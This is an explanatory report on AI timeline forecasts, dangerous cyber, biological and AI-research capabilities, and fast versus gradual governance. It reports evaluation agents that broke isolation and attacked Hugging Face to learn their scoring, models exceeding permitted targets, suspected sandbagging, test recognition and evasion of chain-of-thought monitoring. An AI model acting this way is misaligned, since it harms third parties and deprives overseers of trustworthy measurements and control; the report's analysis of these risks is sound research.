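# How soon dangerous AI capabilities could arrive, and what that means for fast or slow governance

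## What is being forecast and what must be chosen

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. They matter for public policy because some abilities could contribute to large-scale harm. These *dangerous capabilities* include carrying out advanced cyberattacks, helping someone make a biological weapon, and acting in ways that developers can no longer stop. A law that takes five years to pass and enforce will come too late if such capabilities are two years away. But if they are thirty years away, a rushed law may restrict harmless work and miss the systems that eventually cause harm.

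The subject became more urgent in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They concluded that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the research. Several forecasters then moved their forecasts to earlier dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that people who fear AI could take control from humans used to place the worst outcome perhaps a decade away and now speak of the next few years. It adds that many premises of their argument remain hotly contested.

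### The milestones

A forecast such as "AI by 2030" is meaningful only if it specifies what the AI must be able to do. The most common milestone, *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), is also the least settled. It roughly means AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, but forecasters define it differently. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel requires AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person does, in any white-collar work. A February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that existing systems already qualify.

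In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord cites the *Nature* piece and compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for being inside the cloud, but once they reach the first haze, they cannot agree on whether they have entered it. Ord concludes that the concept of AGI is useful for planning when AGI is far off and much less useful when it is near.

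Ord prefers *transformative AI*, a milestone defined by effects on the world. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were misaligned with human ones, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chooses this threshold because most plans need to produce results before it, and changes that large would disrupt any plan that matured later.

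*Superintelligence* is a higher level of capability. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

The same group also defines narrower milestones by the choices an AI company would make. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the *Automated Coder* as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places a harder milestone, the *superhuman AI researcher*, roughly where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the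 world's best human researchers without any AI. This milestone gets so much attention because it could start *recursive self-improvement*, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same faster.

The choice of milestone can move a date by almost two decades:

| Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Likely at some point in 2027 (made in November 2026, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown) | Lifland and colleagues |
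| AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 (same date and assumption) | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI that learns on the job like a human, for any white-collar work | Median 2032 (Dwarkesh Patel, before the revisions of November 2026) | Forethought |
| AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | *My AI Opinions* |
| Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 (Ege Erdil, before the revisions of November 2026) | Forethought |

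Part of this spread is real disagreement between people, and part comes from forecasts being made at different times. But the first two rows differ even though they come from the same forecasters on the same day. Both also assume that governments and companies don't deliberately slow AI development. If they do, a later arrival would not show that the forecasters were wrong.

Dangerous capabilities could arrive before any of these milestones. An AI system could be expert at breaking into computer networks and still be unable to run a small office. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, describe AI as already superhuman at many aspects of cybersecurity, although there is no consensus that AGI has arrived. AGI forecasts are therefore a poor substitute for forecasts of dangerous capabilities, and the dates they give will often be too late.

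People can disagree about whether a milestone has been met even when it is defined by a number. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold is met if AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research, and automation by AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged from the METR report that the company had already crossed it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

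### A timeline is a distribution

Strictly, a timeline is a probability distribution over the dates on which a milestone could arrive, though people often state it as a single year. Three measures describe most of the distribution. The *mode* is the most likely year. The *median* is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. The *80% interval* is the range of dates with a 10% chance of arrival before it starts and a 10% chance of arrival after it ends.

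These numbers can differ widely. Earlier in 2026 Kokotajlo published a distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. He has since moved his dates forward, but the shape is typical, with a steep rise in the near future and then a long tail to the right.

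The tail exists partly because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but has no limit on how late it can come. Uncertainty about the rate of progress also contributes. Suppose AI needs 12 more units of progress and gains 4 units a year, give or take 2. The milestone is 3 years away at 4 units a year, 2 years away at 6, and 6 years away at 2. An error of 2 units a year therefore brings the date forward by one year or pushes it back by three.

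Forecasters also have specific reasons to expect delay. *My AI Opinions* mentions that AI may be harder to improve at the top of the human range, where there is less training data, and that it may lack the lasting memory that jobs require. It adds that a shortage of computing power around 2028 could slow AI more than expected. The dates after 2045 mostly reflect the chance that the author is "fundamentally wrong about everything". The main argument for earlier dates is recursive self-improvement, and the author admits not knowing how fast it would go.

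Some public disagreements about AI timelines look smaller when forecasts are given as wide distributions. One person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another replies that ten or twenty years is more likely. Ord points out that both can be right about the same distribution, and both claims fit his own, which has a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Naming a single year also encourages people to judge a forecast by whether the event happens that year. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) recalls that when the *AI 2027* scenario came out, its writers expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than in their story. He says the hype ran slightly ahead of what people believed.

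When a government considers a measure, the chance that the capability arrives before the measure takes effect usually matters more than the median arrival date. That chance depends on the measure's *lead time*, the time from the decision to pursue it to the day it has effect. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's earlier distribution gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029. On those numbers, a rule that took effect on the last day of the term would have a 28% chance of coming too late, even though the median arrival date was later.

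### How "short" and "long" changed their meaning

Forecasters usually sort themselves into camps with short and long timelines, but the meanings of "short" and "long" have shifted. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described the shift in "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short", an essay published in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, on 1 April 2025.

The forum post *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack* reproduces the opening of Toner's essay. She recalls that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines argued that extremely advanced AI might arrive in perhaps 10 or 20 years, so preparation should begin at once. People with long timelines answered that nothing pointed to such AI in the next 30 years or so. Toner mentions a 2016 post that spent 8,500 words justifying a more than 10% chance of such AI by 2036. She mostly writes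 "human-level AI" instead of "AGI", because the vaguer phrase prompts readers to ask "human-level at what?".

By 2025 the short camp was talking about the next five years, and many in the long camp about the next 10 or 20. A forecast of 10 or 20 years had once seemed alarmingly early, and the short camp had wanted to start preparing for it. The old argument for waiting is therefore weaker now that many in the long camp hold that view. One reader of the forum post objected that opinion had shifted only in tech circles, and described a room of computational physicists who laughed at the idea that AI might soon replace them. The shift is limited evidence because it records a change of opinion among people who follow AI closely, and they could all be wrong.

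Expectations about when AGI will arrive have swung both later and earlier, and a legislature that restarted its work at each swing would finish nothing. During 2025, the forecast for strong AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting site, moved from July 2031 to November 2033. Wiblin recorded an explanation of this delay in January 2026. Later that year, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) called that explanation possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published, because expectations had swung back just as he finished the research.

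### Four dates for one capability

"When will AI be able to do this?" can refer to four different dates:

- A model first has the capability inside the company that trained it.
- The company releases that model, to selected customers or to the public.
- Others copy the capability, by theft, by imitation or through their own research.
- Someone uses the capability to do damage, or the AI system does damage without anyone's instruction.

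The first date is the hardest for outsiders to see. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that the models behind the speed-up at Anthropic were unreleased. The company had finished training three of them between July and October 2026. METR's researchers could study the effects of these models, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that outside observers and policymakers struggle to get a strong sense of the pace of research because most of it happens inside the leading companies. He defended the redactions by saying that the details could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. Such secrecy may delay copying, but it also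 means that governments learn later that they have something to regulate.

Others could copy a dangerous capability soon after the first developer has it. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. If copying takes longer, society can use the time to prepare. Toner calls this period the "adaptation buffer" and thinks making the most of it is a more realistic answer to AI misuse than trying to stop the technology from spreading.

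AI systems can cause damage before they are released. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) discusses the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was still testing took over the computers running their own evaluation. A rule that applied only to released products would not have covered those agents, but a rule on training or internal use could have, if someone outside the company had been able to check compliance.

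Ordinary economic use, by contrast, may lag far behind capability. *My AI Opinions* defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them, and gives a 50% chance that the gap lasts less than ten years. This lag offers little reassurance about harm, because a criminal group needs only a working copy and does not have to satisfy regulators or fit a new tool into its work as employers do.

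### Two strategies

Governments that take these risks seriously have two broad strategies, which differ in speed, how binding they are, and how easy they are to reverse.

The first is to quickly impose *binding limits*, which are enforceable rules that cap, pause or license the development or deployment of AI. Lifland and colleagues want an immediate pause or a substantial slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

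The second is *gradual institution-building*. Governments develop expertise, standards, auditors, agencies and agreements step by step, and add obligations as evidence accumulates. Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, largely take this approach. They recommend 23 measures, including more transparency about automated AI research, more technical ability inside government, and technology that rival countries could use to verify an agreement. Each measure should have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely. Fist and colleagues are not sure that slowing AI development would do more good than harm, but they want thresholds set in advance so that companies would move resources away from the riskiest research if AI crossed one. Such a threshold is a *trigger*: an observable condition, fixed in advance, that brings a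 stricter rule into force.

The measures that can be adopted fastest are often not the strictest. A legislature could pass a simple reporting duty within months, but it would constrain developers only lightly. A treaty that banned certain training runs might take years to negotiate and then constrain them very tightly. Companies can act faster than legislatures or treaty negotiators. They can start a voluntary slowdown immediately, though any participant can also leave it immediately. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a slowdown by all the leading developers. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with it.

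A strict policy is not necessarily hard to reverse, either. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China halt frontier AI research together for a couple of years. Semafor's *View* likes much of the plan but compares it to a fairy tale, because it needs world leaders to set aside politics and self-interest. The halt is severe, but it is meant to end. By contrast, a modest new agency may acquire a budget, staff and allies, and outlast any pause. Waiting has irreversible effects too, since no later law can recover a stolen model.

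Decision-makers still have to judge how likely AI systems with dangerous capabilities are to arrive within the next few years, and how that likelihood affects the choice between imposing binding limits quickly and building institutions gradually.

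## Which dangerous capabilities exist already

AI systems already have some dangerous capabilities, but others are less developed or less certain, so a single arrival date for "dangerous AI" would be misleading. By early December 2026, OpenAI's newest models could take over a simulated company network that security specialists had hardened against attack. A group of AI agents had also carried out a real cyberattack that nobody had asked for. The evidence on biological weapons was thinner and mixed. AI had begun to speed up AI research but had not replaced the researchers.

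Developers define most of the thresholds themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends the safeguards each model needs, so the company both sets the thresholds and judges its models against them, although outside evaluators contribute results.

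### Cyberattack

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, explained the threshold in those terms and announced that GPT-6 Astra had become the company's first model to meet it. The previous generation had stood one level lower, at High, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.)

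OpenAI based the designation on several tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Known flaws may appear in a model's training data, so OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again far outperformed the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The gap was smaller on a harder test called ExploitGym, where Astra scored 42.4% and Sol scored 30.3%, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*.

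Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, compares Astra with Sol on tasks that involve real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% at the easy level, up from Sol's 14%, and 39% at the hard level, up from 17%. Neither model solved any tasks at the top level, "Elite". Astra was therefore well short of the best human attackers on at least some problems when OpenAI declared it Critical.

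Such tests mostly measure one skill at a time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates leading models, also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. Its range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to finish it. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in April 2026. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average.

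Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes a further round in May, which included "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents results from a much harder range, released on 1 December. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

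| Range | Model | Complete takeovers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | The Decoder |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (May) | 6 of 10 | Help Net Security |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (May) | 3 of 10 | Help Net Security |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (May) | 3 of 10 | Help Net Security |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Mathur |
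| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | Mathur |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Mathur |

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Unlike The Last Ones, it contained no planted route for the attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the models were given only the objective of gaining administrative control of the research systems. They then formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

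AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt.

Several features of the test made the models' task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection ran on the simulated computers, but no security team watched for or responded to intruders. One important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems earlier than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC, who warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any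 hardened organisation.

In other respects, the results may understate the danger. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI did not measure what a human attacker could achieve with a model's help, and it described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). There is strong evidence that leading models can take over a reasonably secure but unmonitored network, but nobody has yet published comparable evidence for networks with alert defenders.

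Actual attacks have so far been less sophisticated. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, though some of that increase may reflect greater attention to AI. Late that month an attack disrupted online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, and the prime minister told Parliament that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the government had not finished its forensic work or named the tools. The NCSC found that AI had made recent AI-assisted attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and doing only what ordinary attackers could do.

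### Biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI's High threshold for biology describes a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in 2025, but its *GPT-5* system card describes this as a precaution, taken without definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. The Critical rating in cybersecurity was instead based on attacks that OpenAI had seen the model carry out in tests.

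Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with only basic technical training pursue known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could significantly help more capable teams pursue novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Anthropic applies safeguards against CB-1 misuse to its leading models. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2.

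The most direct evidence about novices comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, the trial assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. Among participants with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

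Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, chance could easily hide a real effect. A simple 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 6 points better, so the trial does not rule out that AI nearly doubled the completion rate. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, a range that also allows for no effect.

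The trial is still good evidence that chatbots available in mid-2025 could not turn most untrained people into competent virologists within weeks. Fewer than one participant in ten finished the work, with or without AI. But the trial provides little evidence about newer models and none about people who already have laboratory training. Someone with years to practise, or a skilled team stuck on one difficult step, might gain much more from AI.

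AISI's findings at the end of 2025 were less reassuring. According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI found that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously couldn't do, and that models outscored PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge. The laboratory finding is compatible with the trial if AI helps with particular steps but rarely gets a beginner through all of them.

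Tests of newer models have not settled the question. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, reviews the November 2026 system card, in which OpenAI rated both new models High for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI's own high-level biology scores had fallen slightly since GPT-6 Astra. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found gains and losses. Two leading experts judged the new Astra weak at devising threats. The blogger suspects that the model recognised the tests and underperformed, a behaviour known as *sandbagging*. That would explain the inconsistent scores, but so would ordinary differences between tests. OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that crosses its Critical threshold in biology, which suggests that it considers such a model plausible.

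### Automated AI research

Developers track the ability to automate AI research because it could bring every other dangerous capability sooner, even though it does no damage by itself. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI compares a High model to a capable mid-career research engineer assisting every researcher at the company. Critical means that AI research is fully automated. A superhuman AI research scientist would count as Critical, as would a sustained period in which OpenAI achieved a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it needed in 2024.

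OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI determined that Astra, but not Sol, met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Astra was the first model OpenAI had released at that level. None of the GPT-5.6 models had reached it earlier in the year.

The tests for High resemble parts of a researcher's job. In one, a model receives the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments and must identify what went wrong. In another, it must write a small program that runs faster on an OpenAI chip than an existing version and produces the same output. In further tests, it must shorten the training of a small language model or improve an already-trained model within a fixed budget. According to thezvi, Astra made a huge jump on the training-speed test.

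None of these tasks requires a model to choose what to study, so success on all of them would still not meet the Critical definition. They also don't measure how much faster a company's research goes overall, which METR investigated in its study of Anthropic. The gap between the two GPT-6.2 models depends on the measure. Sol scored very close to Astra on OpenAI's version of a *capabilities index*, which combines many benchmarks into one score, but other tests showed large differences.

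OpenAI also worries that a model helping with research could alter test results or plant weaknesses in research software. Such changes might look like ordinary work, and they could undermine the safety measures of future models if human reviewers missed them.

### Acting outside authorised limits

OpenAI's framework has no High or Critical level for a model that does things its operators have not allowed. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers such behaviour in chapters on alignment and monitoring, separately from the capability thresholds. The tests in those chapters mostly measure how often a model breaks a rule when given the opportunity. A low rate can be reassuring for a single conversation, but it is much less so for a company that runs millions of tasks.

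The clearest case, the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, happened outside any planned test of this behaviour. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software, disclosed the attack. Four days later, OpenAI found that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and METR concluded that they had mainly been trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

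The agents needed only an ordinary objective and enough skill to attack an outside company, not a hostile goal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident a genuine AI safety accident and a failure of alignment, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI παρουσιάζει το Astra ως αφετηρία της εποχής AGI* (2026). Some systems already exceed their authority in ways that harm third parties, so "acting beyond human control" is no longer purely a forecast, although the incident does not show that agents could survive a determined effort to shut them down.

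GPT-6 Astra was not among the models involved. On a test that OpenAI designed in response, Astra never went beyond its permitted target, while GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards did so in 48% of cases, according to Finance.ua. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for security work, stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time on a related test.

OpenAI produced these figures itself, and they are becoming harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently outside tests, so the measured rate of rule-breaking could fall while the true rate stays the same. In some tests, Astra was also better at evading *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which a person or another AI reads the reasoning a model writes before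 it acts.

### From a passed threshold to actual harm

A model that crosses a capability threshold meets only one of the conditions for a disaster. "Severe harm requires a chain of successful steps", OpenAI wrote in a passage that thezvi quotes in *GPT-5.6*, and the company tries to place barriers along that chain. In a cyberattack, for example, an attacker must obtain the model, get past its refusals, gain initial access to the target's network, avoid detection and then do damage.

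Suppose an attack has five independent steps and each succeeds 70% of the time, so the whole attack succeeds about 17% of the time. If AI raises each step's success rate to 90%, the whole attack succeeds about 59% of the time. The barriers can therefore hold for a long time and then weaken quickly as models improve. Real attackers can also retry a failed step unless the failure alerts a defender, and retrying costs little when a complete run costs $168.

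Companies add barriers by controlling access. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses to write working attacks, and OpenAI reserves less restricted versions for approved security professionals. GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, went first to selected companies and defenders. Researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla has begun to fix them. Early access gives defenders a chance to use a capability before attackers have it.

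These controls can fail. By December 2025, AISI had bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the time it needed to find a general method had grown from minutes to several hours. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models resisted such bypasses less well than it wanted and adjusted their refusals before release.

The controls also apply only while a company keeps the model on its own computers. Anyone can download an *open-weight model*, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten months in 2025.

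If that lag held for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI designated Critical at the start of September 2026, models of similar cyber ability would be available for download between January and April 2027. The longer lag of 2025 would give March to July 2027, still less than a year after the capability first appeared. These projections are rough. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight developers will match the recent jumps in capability that began with Claude Mythos Preview.

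## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI completes

Many forecasters predict when AI will gain the capabilities it still lacks by extending a trend in what models can do. The best-known trend comes from METR, which since March 2025 has rated models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's *time horizon* is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

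Models soon score close to 100% on most benchmarks, and scores on an old test are hard to compare with scores on its harder replacement. So METR measured tasks by how long they take humans, a scale that applies to any task. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a 2025 essay from Second Thoughts, describes how this allowed METR to place six years of models on one chart. GPT-2, from 2019, managed tasks that take humans about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed tasks that take about 50 minutes.

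### How METR measures a time horizon

The procedure has five steps:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, that a computer can score automatically. The version of January 2026 has 228 tasks, and the shortest take a person a few seconds.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR records how long they take. Where it has no recorded time, it uses an estimate.
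3. AI models attempt the same tasks.
4. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. It then reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.
5. METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, with the horizons on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line.

The curve in step 4 is a logistic curve. If T is the human time for a task and H₅₀ is the model's 50% horizon, the chance of success is

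p(T) = 1 / (1 + (T / H₅₀)^b)

where b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of H₅₀ / 4^(1/b). When b is small, a model can have a long 50% horizon and a short 80% horizon.

The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Todd put them at about 14 hours and only 1 hour in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Those figures imply a b of roughly 0.53. On the same curve, the model would reach 90% success on 13-minute tasks and 99% on tasks of about eight seconds, although the curve is unreliable so far from its middle.

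The horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long the model works unattended. A model with a 14-hour horizon may finish a 14-hour task in much less time.

### From a horizon to a date

A straight line on a logarithmic scale corresponds to exponential growth, so the forecast is

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/D)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time that has passed and D is the doubling time. Rearranged, the time needed to reach a target is D × log₂(target / H₀).

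In May 2026 METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 54 times as long, or about 5.75 doublings away. If the horizon doubles every 4.2 months, models would complete month-long tasks at 80% success 24 months later, in May 2028. The table repeats the calculation for other endpoints and doubling times.

| Task length at 80% success | Doublings from May 2026 | D = 89 days | D = 4.2 months | D = 196 days |
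|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 3.7 | April 2027 | August 2027 | April 2028 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 5.75 | October 2027 | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | August 2028 | August 2029 | May 2031 |

METR estimated the 196-day doubling time from models released since 2019 and the 89-day one from models released since 2024. Both are for the 50% horizon, so using them here assumes that the 80% horizon grows at the same rate. The AI Security Institute's estimate of 4.2 months is for the 80% horizon itself, so it suits this starting point best.

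The forecast depends on the doubling time and on the task length chosen as the endpoint, and the data alone determine neither. The choice of doubling time moves the projected date for AI completing tasks that take a person a working month by 20 months. The choice of endpoint matters even more. At 4.2 months per doubling, AI would reach tasks that take a working year two years after it reaches tasks that take a working week.

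The estimated doubling time depends heavily on which models the forecaster includes. METR's fit to models since 2023 gives 131 days, between its two other figures. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. The choice of tasks also matters: when METR revised its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over 5.75 doublings, that brings the forecast forward by almost four months, although no model had improved. The same revision cut the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

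The endpoint is harder to justify, because nobody has established which horizon corresponds to AGI or to any dangerous capability. Second Thoughts points out that many people took METR's original paper to predict AGI within five years. The paper predicted only that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks in that time, if its results carried over to real work. Some dangers could also arrive well before AI can complete month-long tasks. Claude Mythos Preview has already completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack that would take human experts an estimated 20 hours.

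The formula also assumes that D stays constant. Todd reports that many people expect the horizon eventually to grow faster than exponentially. They reason that a model that can plan and correct errors well enough for tasks of several weeks should also be able to handle tasks of several months. One of his readers replied that a junior software developer who can build a major feature with little supervision is still far from able to direct a project that lasts years. D could instead rise if developers run short of chips or money.

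### Where the measurement gives out

METR can measure a model's time horizon accurately only if its suite contains tasks that the model fails, and such tasks are now scarce. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used in the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less. The January 2026 suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

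Estimates for recent models are highly uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 4.2 months, progress from 5 to 66 hours would take more than a year. David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it said its own figures were not robust.

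Adding longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new 32-hour tasks, with two people timed on each. The testing alone would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

A noisy measurement can mislead forecasters in either direction, and so far in 2026 some have expected too little. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be no more than about 40 hours. By March she considered this much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The leading model's horizon had risen from about 5 hours to about 12 in less than three months, though she did not take the exact figure literally.

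Even a precise horizon would describe only a certain kind of work. METR scores its tasks from 0 to 16 for "messiness", which covers the complications of real work. The longer tasks in the original study averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists further differences from real work that METR acknowledges: the tasks involve no other people or AI agents, they rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. Witkin also objects that METR based its figures for how long tasks take humans on a very small and unrepresentative group of people.

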